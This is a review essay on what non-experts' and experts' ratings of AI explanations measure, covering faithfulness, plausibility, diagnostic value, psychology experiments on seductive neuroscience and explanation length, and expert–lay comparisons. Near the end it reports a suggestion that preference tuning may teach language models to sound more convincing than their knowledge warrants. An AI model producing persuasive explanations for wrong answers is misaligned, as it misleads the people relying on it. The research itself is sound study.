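# What non-experts' ratings of explanations measure in medicine, bird identification and code review

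## What a rating of an explanation could be measuring

Many AI systems explain their answers. A program that reads chest X-rays may shade the part of the lung on which it based its diagnosis, a bird-identification app may list field marks, and a code-review tool may add a sentence on why a line is risky. Explainable AI is the field that develops and tests these explanations. One of the cheapest ways to test an explanation is to show it to people and ask them to rate it.

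A phone app might label a photograph "purple finch" and explain that the bird has a red head and breast. Someone who has never opened a field guide might rate this explanation 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. This person is a lay rater, someone without training in the domain of the explanation. The 6 could mean that the red caught the rater's eye, that the sentence sounded like something a birder would say, or that the explanation helped the rater work out whether "purple finch" was right. The app's builders presumably hoped for the last of these.

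### Five qualities of an explanation

Salience is how strongly a feature of an image, text or piece of code draws attention, whether or not the feature matters to the answer. A bird's red breast is salient, and so is a ruler next to a mole in a skin photograph.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating the two. Their example is a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce text people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model's own processing. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful reason for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,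 and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. On their account, human scores therefore measure plausibility, whatever raters are asked. The argument is stronger as a reason to rule out faithfulness than as evidence that scores measure plausibility, because a score could instead reflect salience or usefulness.

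Definitions of plausibility vary, and the differences matter when the raters are laypeople. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats plausibility as agreement with the user's prior knowledge of the task, while *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats it as agreement with domain knowledge or the true answer. These nearly coincide for a radiologist but can be far apart for someone who has never studied an X-ray. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) also notes that what convinces a domain expert may not convince a layperson. For ratings, the relevant sense of plausibility is whether the explanation convinces the person giving the score.

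Factual correctness is how much of an explanation is true of the case it explains. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists scored it from 1 to 7 for explanations of chest X-ray findings. The statements about the image can be mostly true or mostly false whether or not the diagnosis is right.

Diagnostic value is how much an explanation helps its reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A factually good explanation can still lack it. Kayser and colleagues call such an explanation "convincing" when the AI is right but "misleading" when the AI is wrong. They call a factually poor explanation "revealing" when the AI is wrong, since it exposes the error, and "confusing" when the AI is right.

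### One photograph, four explanations

An explanation can be strong in one of these qualities and weak in another. In an invented example, an app misidentifies a photograph of a male house finch on a spruce branch as a purple finch. The model responded mainly to the spruce, because most purple finches in its training photographs sat in conifers. The app might display any of these four explanations.

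| Explanation (invented) | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| "Bright red head and breast." | Salience: it is the first thing anyone sees | Diagnostic value: males of both species are red there |
| "The wine-red back and unmarked flanks are classic for an adult male purple finch." | Plausibility: it sounds like a field guide | Factual correctness: this bird has a brown back and streaked flanks |
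| "The regions showing spruce needles contributed most to the output." | Faithfulness: this is what drove the answer | Plausibility: the reader expects to hear about the bird |
| "Crisp brown streaks on the flanks: evidence against purple finch." | Diagnostic value: the streaks point to a house finch | Faithfulness: the model made no use of them |

Three of the four explanations are factually correct, but only the one about streaks is relevant to identifying the finch. The spruce explanation might make a thoughtful reader suspicious. But if the model relies on the background just as heavily when it is right, the reader would be as suspicious of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

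The streaks explanation is both useful and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg described a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a heat map over a text highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would perform better with these maps because they would trust answers that came with sensible-looking maps and doubt those that came with silly ones, even though every map would misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. The case also shows that explanations can have diagnostic value just by looking worse when the answers are worse.

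Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, point out that a person looking at a strange heat map cannot tell whether the model went wrong or the method that drew the map did. Distrusting the model's answer is the correct response only if the model went wrong.

### Formats and raters

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the regions said to have driven the model's output, which may include a patch that nobody would otherwise notice. A natural-language explanation is a written reason. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, and a concept-based explanation lists named features, such as a striped chest, that the model is said to have detected. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) mocked up several of these for Merlin, a bird-identification app with over a million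 downloads, along with a prototype format that matches boxed parts of the user's photograph to parts of training photographs. A code-review comment is also a natural-language explanation, but it often gives the answer and the reason together, so a rater can hardly score the reason by itself.

Raters differ in how much they know about the subject and how much they know about AI, and the two are easy to mix up. Kim and colleagues sorted their 20 interviewees separately by their knowledge of birds and of AI. One participant had a strong background in AI but knew nothing about birds, and so would be a lay rater of an explanation of a bird identification. An experienced birder who knew nothing about AI would be a domain expert. *Evaluating Explainability* describes a radiologist as a "non-AI expert", meaning an expert in the domain but not in AI.

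Non-task experts, a middle group, are professionals in the wider field who do not specialise in the task, such as emergency physicians reading chest X-rays. The 85 participants in Kayser and colleagues' study were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, so their ratings are not lay ratings.

The standard reason for asking lay people, given in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), is that they are a larger and cheaper pool of participants than domain experts. The paper sets out three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, domain experts do the real task with the help of the explanations, for instance doctors diagnosing patients. At the middle level, lay people do simplified tasks. The lowest level involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy such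 as sparsity.

For the lay level, they suggested tests such as asking people to pick the better of two explanations, or to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation). They wanted the results to depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct. That is sensible for comparing formats, but it discards the information needed to detect diagnostic value.

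### What people say, what they do, and whether they end up right

Studies of explanations measure three things. Stated ratings are what people report about helpfulness, trust and satisfaction. Reliance is what people do after reading an explanation, mainly whether they follow the AI's advice. Accuracy is whether their final answer is right. Papers often cite one of these measures as if it were another, but the evidence is fairly clear that they can't substitute for one another.

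In the best-known demonstration, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), online participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The 65 people who saw explanations got lists of recognised ingredients in one half of the session and photographs of similar plates in the other. They trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 68% chose the lists as more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ between the formats, so the gap appears only when the AI's errors are analysed separately.

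Ratings are not a good guide to reliance either. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, people's stated trust in the AI correlated only weakly with how often they used its explanations (r = .26).

How often people rely on advice doesn't show whether the advice was good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, and found that several reported such rates, either how often participants agreed with the AI or how often they switched to its answer. They call reliance appropriate only when people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Following the AI when it is wrong is overreliance. Most of the experiments had participants answer once before seeing the advice, so that researchers could separate people who changed their answer after seeing it from people who already agreed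 with the AI.

Participants' accuracy can also mislead. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a participant who copies every answer scores 90% without reading any explanations. Even in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, groups that behave differently can have the same accuracy. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants who saw the model's raw reasoning trace and those who saw arguments for and against the answer both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. But the trace readers accepted more of the right answers (75% against 67.7%) and more of the wrong ones (54% against 46.9%).

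Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, though they had become more confident.

### A test and an index

A rating tracks a quality if changing that quality alone changes the rating. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which an explanation stays the same word for word, but the system behind it is replaced with one that has a different decision process. The explanation was faithful to the original system but does not describe how the new one decides. Raters see the same screen in both cases, so they have no reason to change their rating. Ratings by people who see only the screen, whether experts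 or lay raters, therefore cannot track faithfulness.

Ratings can only partly measure factual correctness. Changing "streaked flanks" to "unmarked flanks" in a bird identification affects the rating only if the rater checks the flanks, and that rater will also find the explanation less plausible. In practice, it is difficult to change one quality of an explanation without changing others, and much of the disagreement between studies is due to what else changed.

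A simpler calculation needs no manipulation, only ratings and a record of which AI answers were right:

*D* = (mean rating of explanations for right answers) − (mean rating of explanations for wrong answers)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that written reasons are rated 6, 5, 6 and 5 beside four right answers and 5, 6, 5 and 6 beside four wrong ones. Their average is 5.5 and *D* is 0. Lists of field marks are rated 5, 4, 5 and 4 beside right answers and 3, 2, 3 and 2 beside wrong ones, so their average is 3.5 and *D* is 2. A developer who picked the format with the higher average would choose written reasons, even though their ratings don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

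Something similar may be going on in real data. Palod and colleagues asked after each problem whether the explanation had helped the participant to understand how the AI reached its answer. Working back from their published percentages gives the share of "helpful" verdicts for right and wrong answers separately:

| Explanation | Helpful overall | Helpful, AI right | Helpful, AI wrong | Difference |
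|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument for the answer | 83% | 84% | 82% | 2 points |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 76% | 69% | 7 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64% | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 57% | 62% | 51% | 11 points |

The best-liked format has the smallest difference and the least-liked has the largest. With 25 participants per format and eight problems each, even the 11-point difference could be due to chance, so the ordering is weak evidence at most.

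One advantage of the index is that *D* doesn't change when an explanation style makes raters more generous to everything, because both means rise. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports this kind of shift in 14 AI models acting as judges. Plausible explanations cut their rejections of right answers by roughly 11 percentage points and also cut their rejections of wrong answers. In signal-detection theory, this is a change of criterion (a greater readiness to accept) rather than a gain in discriminability (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones).

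A positive *D* can come from what raters already knew. A rater who can recognize a house finch will give a low rating to any explanation that calls it a purple finch. Comparing her ratings with those of people who judge the answers without explanations shows how much the explanations added. *D* also doesn't identify what raters responded to. If the AI happened to write better when it was right, polished prose would make *D* positive.

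### Three readings of a lay rating

With faithfulness out of the running, three accounts of lay ratings remain, and they predict different things.

If ratings depend on salience, the red breast should score higher than the flank streaks whatever the answer is, and making the streaks more conspicuous, say with a bright outline, should raise their score. *D* should be near zero except where the most striking feature is also the diagnostic one. Lay raters and domain experts should disagree most on cases where the diagnostic feature is inconspicuous.

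If people rate explanations by how plausible they sound, ratings should depend on fluency, confidence, technical vocabulary and agreement with what the rater already believes. *D* then depends more on the AI than on the rater. It will be positive if the AI's explanations become clumsy when it is wrong, and it should shrink towards zero as AI systems learn to justify their mistakes as smoothly as their correct answers.

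If ratings follow diagnostic value, *D* should stay positive after researchers match the explanations for style and visual prominence and account for what raters could tell from the answers alone. People should also catch the most errors with the formats they rate highest. Buçinca and colleagues saw the opposite in their experiment with plates of food.

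## Psychology experiments that change the style of an explanation

Well before AI explanations became common, psychologists were changing how an explanation reads or looks without changing its logic, then testing whether people rated it differently. They mostly used explanations of research findings, which suit these experiments because almost anyone can read them but few can check them.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

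The classic experiment comes from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008). Each of its 18 items described a real psychological phenomenon and explained it well or badly. One item was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Both also came in a version with the same added remark, which explained nothing: brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

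The first group of raters were 81 novices, who scored how satisfying they found each explanation from −3 to +3. Each novice read either only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it. Without neuroscience, good explanations averaged 0.86 and circular ones −0.73. With it, the averages were 0.90 and 0.16. Adding neuroscience therefore barely changed the ratings of good explanations but raised those of circular ones by 0.89 points.

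The novices still preferred the good explanations, but the gap between their ratings of good and circular ones shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. This gap is similar to the index *D*, except that here every phenomenon was real. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice a circular explanation of something true, not whether they would notice a false answer.

A second group, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience class, also gave circular explanations higher scores when the explanations mentioned the brain. The third group, 48 neuroscience experts, did not, and they gave good explanations lower scores when these included the irrelevant remark about the brain. A term of neuroscience apparently wasn't enough to stop the remark from influencing the students' ratings, though 22 people is a small group.

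Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, an admiring blog post about the experiment, points out that it is impossible to say whether the effect is "a lot" or "a little". Satisfaction ratings have no natural unit. The best available comparison is with the effect of explanation quality in the same experiment. By that standard, the novices' response to the brain talk was large, because it offset more than half of the amount by which circularity lowered their ratings.

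### Length, jargon and smaller parts

The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so perhaps people were just rewarding length. To separate the two effects, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, padded the versions without neuroscience with superfluous psychological wording and trimmed the versions with neuroscience. The 381 participants, who were undergraduates and online workers, rated long explanations 0.22 points higher than short ones, explanations with neuroscience 0.23 points higher than those without, and good explanations 0.71 points higher than circular ones. The effects of length and neuroscience were independent, and superfluous wording raised ratings about as much as irrelevant neuroscience did.

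In a second experiment, 260 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. They picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain and in 72.0% when both did. When only the circular one mentioned the brain, the figure fell to 51.7%. The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. In 84% of the written justifications that referred to the brain, participants counted it in the explanation's favour. One participant found an explanation more factual "because it is talking about brain parts and stuff", while an online worker dismissed such material as "mumbo jumbo".

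In a third experiment, people rated explanations no differently when they used plain wording, such as "brain scans", than when they used jargon, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". They rated both versions higher than explanations that didn't mention the brain. If lay ratings follow plausibility, then at least in this case the subject matter made the explanations plausible, rather than the technical vocabulary.

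Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, suspected that people may like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes, not just those that mention the brain. They gave 259 people explanations in six fields, from physics to social science. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the males are defending territory, and the circular one was that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The added sentence linked aggression to testosterone, which didn't help explain the bobbing in either version.

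Reductive detail of this kind raised ratings by 0.22 points overall, while good explanations were rated 1.23 points higher than circular ones. The detail raised ratings in five of the six fields, although only the result for psychology was statistically significant on its own. In social science, where the added detail was psychological, it lowered ratings slightly, which counts against a general preference for reductive explanations. Prestige might explain this, since participants ranked the social sciences and psychology lowest of the fields for rigor, difficulty and prestige.

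Some attempts to replicate the reductive effect have also failed. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find it in three preregistered online experiments, some with identical materials, and suggested that it may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023. That failure deserves less weight because the experiment may have been too insensitive to detect much. It also did not find a significant preference for good explanations over circular ones, although nearly every other experiment has.

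The original neuroscience effect has stronger support. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study of 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to professor of neuroscience. As before, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among the less expert. There was no sign that it raised ratings of circular explanations more than those of good ones. In signal-detection terms, the less expert participants became more generous in their ratings but no worse at telling the two kinds of explanation apart.

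The same team had also been running the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture course since 2008, where 887 biology and biochemistry students had each rated one explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience had a different effect on these ratings. The circular explanation's average rating stayed about the same, while the good explanation's fell from 0.83 to 0.28.

| Raters | Irrelevant addition | Good minus circular, without it | Good minus circular, with it |
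|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in the 2008 experiment | Neuroscience | 1.59 | 0.74 |
| Online workers in Hopkins and colleagues | More basic science | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Students in Väth and colleagues' course (shorter scale) | Neuroscience | 0.87 | 0.21 |

The gap narrows in all three rows, but the rows include only samples in which it narrowed. It did not narrow reliably among the undergraduates in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment or among Väth and colleagues' online participants. The classroom result also rests on a single item. The online ratings varied about as much between phenomena as between good and circular explanations, so different items could have produced a different result.

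Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect of irrelevant neuroscience on laypeople. The effect was stronger on satisfaction and self-assessed understanding than on mock-jury verdicts or judgments of how convincing something was. It may differ for AI explanations, because the raters in these experiments read a few sentences about a phenomenon they had no stake in, and nothing happened if they liked a bad explanation. Someone reading a written explanation of a mole on their own arm, as in the dermatology experiments, has more reason to read carefully. Longer texts could strengthen or weaken the effect, since they give careful readers more chances to spot a flaw but give careless readers more to be impressed by.

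### Pictures of brains

If ratings follow salience, a vivid picture should raise them, and for a few years psychologists thought they had shown that it does. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave people a news article claiming that brain scans can detect criminals. Those who saw it with a picture of a brain agreed with its conclusion 0.26 points more, on a four-point scale, than those who saw only the text.

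Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it. They ran ten replications with 1,971 people, using the original materials. In the replications and original data combined, the picture added 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Only one of the ten replications reached statistical significance, and it barely did so.

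To check whether the public had become wary of neuroscience since 2008, they also repeated the test of circular explanations with and without neuroscience text, in five online experiments. The neuroscience text still had an effect. Pooled with the original finding, the effect was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 2.4% for the picture.

The contrast suggests that an explanation's subject matter sways lay raters more than eye-catching images do. Michael and colleagues warn, however, that the two experiments were not matched. The news article already discussed brain scans, which may have persuaded readers before they looked at the picture. The same limitation applies to Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), who found that brain images added nothing to explanations that already contained neuroscience text. Neither test shows how a picture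 would affect ratings of an explanation without neuroscience.

Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, objected to the original claim for a different reason. An image can carry relevant information, and people should then find it persuasive. Even a positive result would not have shown that images persuade people irrationally.

Michael and colleagues guess that the brain image had so little effect because pictures help when they connect to something the person already knows, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does. To someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, a brain scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot. A heat map on a chest X-ray could well be just as unhelpful to a lay rater. But a heat map also marks part of the evidence, which a decorative brain image does not, so the failed replications don't show whether highlighting a feature makes people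 think it is more important.

### Simple, easy and empty explanations

People also have preferences about how many causes an explanation uses. In the first experiment of *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), students diagnosed an alien called Treda, who had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two others caused one symptom each. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease over the pair.

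That is usually good reasoning. Suppose each disease independently affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, or one in fifteen. Then 50 aliens have the single disease, and only about three have both the others (750 × 1/15 × 1/15). Of the students who chose the single disease, 39% justified their choice by saying it was more probable.

Lombrozo then told participants how common the diseases were, and made the pair of diseases more likely than the single one. People still leaned towards the simple explanation, and switched only when the pair was roughly four times as probable. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was. People could overcome the preference when the numbers left no doubt that the complex explanation was likelier. The bias therefore mainly affects people who find the evidence hard to interpret, as lay raters usually do.

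The preference for simple explanations isn't universal, either. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strong when one cause was compared with two as an explanation for two separate effects, modest when there was a single effect, and reversed in another arrangement. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer longer explanations and ones with more causal factors. Preferring longer explanations is compatible with preferring fewer causes, because a long explanation can still give only one cause.

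In *The Seduction of Easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), laypeople read scientific claims in easier or harder versions. Those who read the easier versions agreed more with the claims and were more inclined to trust their own judgment without consulting an expert. A lay rater who finds an AI's explanation easy to follow may therefore give it a high score and also feel qualified to judge it, which is a separate danger from liking a bad explanation.

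Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested a prototype that recommended meals. One group got no explanation, one got a real explanation, and one got a "placebic" explanation, a sentence in the form of a reason that conveyed no information. People reported similar trust after placebic and real explanations. The three groups had only 30 participants in total, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result fits earlier work, also cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the phenomenon.

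### Longer answers from language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used explanations written by AI and compared right answers with wrong ones. The experiments on neuroscience and simplicity did neither. In this study, 301 people saw three language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They were judging the answers rather than rating the explanations, but most knew little about the subjects, so they had little besides the explanations to judge by.

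The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like *D*, the AUC doesn't depend on how generous people are overall.

People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the internal confidence contained a good deal of information about which answers were unreliable, but little of it reached readers.

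In the next experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For one of the models, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the barest version used about 9 words to state only the answer and a level of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

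The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are far behind current ones, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models would often get wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but their readers may be no better at spotting the ones that remain.

Sounding sure also had a strong effect. In a later analysis, the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with answers in which the model had low confidence. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy did not improve on the exam questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, because they could recognise doubtful answers better but didn't know the correct ones.

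### When surface cues are sensible

People who cannot check the facts have to judge an explanation by something else, and simplicity and coherence are reasonable criteria, so these results need not mean that lay raters are gullible. An explanation with fewer causes is usually more probable, and people may use simplicity to estimate probabilities they are unsure of, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe. Incoherence in an explanation is a reason to doubt its source, whatever the subject. Even a mention of brain scans might suggest to someone outside the field that somebody took measurements.

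The reply is right about the raters, but whether a cue is worth following depends on the source of the explanation. The cue is useful only as long as it accompanies correct answers. In the experiment with language models, "I am not sure" was informative when it reflected the model's confidence, but not when the researchers added it regardless of that confidence.

The length of an explanation used to be some evidence that its writer knew the subject, because long explanations take a person effort to write and people who know nothing often run out of things to say. A language model can produce 115 words for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that training may make the problem worse. Developers tune models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so the models may learn to be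 more convincing than their knowledge warrants. If they are right, training models on lay ratings would gradually weaken the cues that made those ratings reasonable.

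## Experts and lay people rating the same explanations

In the 2008 neuroscience experiment, an irrelevant remark about brain scans raised novices' ratings of circular explanations but not experts'. Several studies have since asked people with different amounts of training to judge AI explanations, and most report that the groups differ. This can mean that experts score everything higher or lower than lay people but rank the explanations in the same order, that the two groups rank them differently, or that they give similar scores for different reasons.

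A developer choosing an explanation format can ignore a difference between expert and lay scores if both groups rank the formats in the same order, but not if their rankings differ. The two groups can also give similar ratings for different reasons, and this can stay hidden as long as the AI's explanations are accurate. A novice and an ornithologist might both like an explanation that mentions streaked flanks, the novice because it sounds specific and the ornithologist because she looked at the flanks. Their ratings would differ only when the app began to mention streaks that weren't there.

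### Same order, different levels

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, surveyed 156 people, from dermatology specialists to people with no medical training. The explanations were synthetic pictures of skin lesions, either "exemplars", which the model put in the same class as the patient's lesion, or "counter-exemplars", which it put in another class. In each of ten questions, participants used these pictures to choose between two diagnoses for an unlabelled lesion. They then rated their confidence in the AI's label for another lesion from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the explanation, and finally said how much the pictures had helped.

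Medical experts found the pictures considerably more helpful than everyone else did, but both groups found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars. The experts also chose the right diagnosis more often (91% against 79% for people without medical knowledge). Nobody classified lesions without the pictures, so the survey can't show how much the pictures contributed to either figure.

The sixth question deliberately showed a wrong label, with exemplars and counter-exemplars to match. Participants never learned which labels were right, so they had to notice the error themselves. The experts' average confidence fell from 78 on the first five questions to 56 on the sixth. The average for all participants, including the experts, fell from 69 to 60, so the non-experts' confidence presumably fell by even less. On the last four questions, the experts' confidence was 14 points lower than on the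 first five, while the overall average had nearly recovered.

This is a rough version of the index *D*, at about 22 points for experts and 9 for the whole sample. It is based on a single wrong label, and the sixth picture may simply have been harder. The explanation also did some harm, because seeing the pictures raised participants' confidence on average, and raised it most on the wrong label.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared 94 members of the public with 69 medical students, who aren't yet doctors. Both groups read about fictitious patients and saw the output of QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk. For one patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked and had trouble swallowing, QCancer estimated a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer.

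The researchers explained these estimates with two methods. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over many combinations of the other factors, and participants saw the result as a chart. Occlusion-1, a simpler method, resets one factor to a healthy patient's value and measures how much the risk changes. Participants saw this result either as a chart or as text, which stated, for example, that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.793%. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they would trust it. The table shows how many points higher they rated the Occlusion-1 versions than the SHAP chart.

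| Advantage over the SHAP chart | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Trust, Occlusion-1 text | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Trust, Occlusion-1 chart | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Rago and colleagues see some contradiction between the groups on trust, because the text beat the SHAP chart significantly only among the public, and the Occlusion-1 chart beat it significantly only among the students. But significance in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The simpler method did better in all eight comparisons, and the largest gap between the columns is 0.47 points. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.36 for that gap, so it could easily be chance.

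Both groups also overestimated their own understanding. They rated it between 5.5 and 6.8 on average, but when they had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, they did about as well as guessing, except that the medical students did better with Occlusion-1.

In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024), the experts were five researchers who had published on explainable AI. They and five online workers each scored 30 written explanations of why a model had labelled a picture as, say, a lakeside or a wall clock. Anyone can recognise a wall clock, so the online workers lacked expertise in AI but not in the domain.

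The explanations came from three systems. The first only captioned the picture ("A bookshelf filled with lots of books"). The second, NLX-GPT, wrote a short reason. The third, the study's own, listed the visual patterns that the most influential parts of the network respond to. On overall quality, the AI researchers gave the systems 2.12, 2.40 and 3.46 out of 5, and the online workers gave them 1.94, 2.02 and 2.54. Both groups ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores was more than twice as large for the AI researchers.

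The AI researchers gave higher scores than the online workers on nearly every question. The exception was the question about how well an explanation helped them understand the model's decision. There, the researchers scored the two older systems lower than the workers did and the new one higher. They presumably knew that a caption describes the picture, not the model. Both groups rated the captions easiest to understand but disagreed about which system was hardest. Each group had only five raters, so that disagreement is weak evidence.

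### When knowledge changes the order

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) found that 22 computer science students and 22 doctors ranked the explanations in clearly different orders. The study's design helps to explain the difference. The doctors came from an eye and ear hospital and a radiology department, so some of them were probably not experts in reading chest X-rays.

Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt a series of image classifiers, and rated each one from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). These ratings measure stated trust in a model rather than the quality of its explanation. For each model, participants saw a heat map that marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. They also saw a score, close to either 0 or 1, for how faithful the map was to the model, which people can't normally judge from a screen. Han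 and colleagues made up the models, maps and scores so that they could change one thing at a time.

There were three tasks. The first was to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, which have an extra line across the hindwings, and both groups had a short lesson beforehand. The second was to tell male monarchs from females, and only the students had a lesson. The third was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and nobody had a lesson.

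The next table shows how much each feature raised trust. Each cell has two values because Han and colleagues measured the effect of the map's placement at both high and low faithfulness scores, and the effect of the score with both well-placed and misplaced maps.

| Group and task | Effect of a well-placed map | Effect of a high faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, butterfly species (lesson) | 0.95 to 1.63 | −0.11 to 0.30 |
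| Students, butterfly sex (lesson) | 1.50 and 1.05 | 0.50 and 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (no lesson) | −0.10 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.80 |
| Doctors, chest X-rays | 1.81 and 1.11 | 0.82 and 0.11 |
| Students, chest X-rays | 0.23 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.09 |

The students cared a lot about where the map pointed on butterflies they had learned about, but hardly at all on X-rays. The doctors cared about this on X-rays, but not on butterflies they hadn't been taught to tell apart. So the same people responded like experts or like lay raters depending on whether they knew what to look for, and a lesson short enough to fit in a survey could change how they responded. This is good evidence that the difference in responses comes from domain knowledge rather than some general difference between doctors and students.

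The doctors rated well-placed maps more favourably than the students did, and misplaced ones less favourably. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average scores, so the doctors' mean trust over the four kinds of explanation on X-rays was only about 0.1 points higher than the students'.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether the map fits what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong. The evidence about laypeople is weaker, since only one of the four tests on them was significant after correction for multiple testing, and that test used butterflies. On X-rays with well-placed maps, the doctors responded more to the faithfulness score than the students did (0.82 against 0.32), although neither effect reached the significance threshold. A more cautious reading is that the students had very little on which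 to base their trust. One of them used the score for the lungs "because I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

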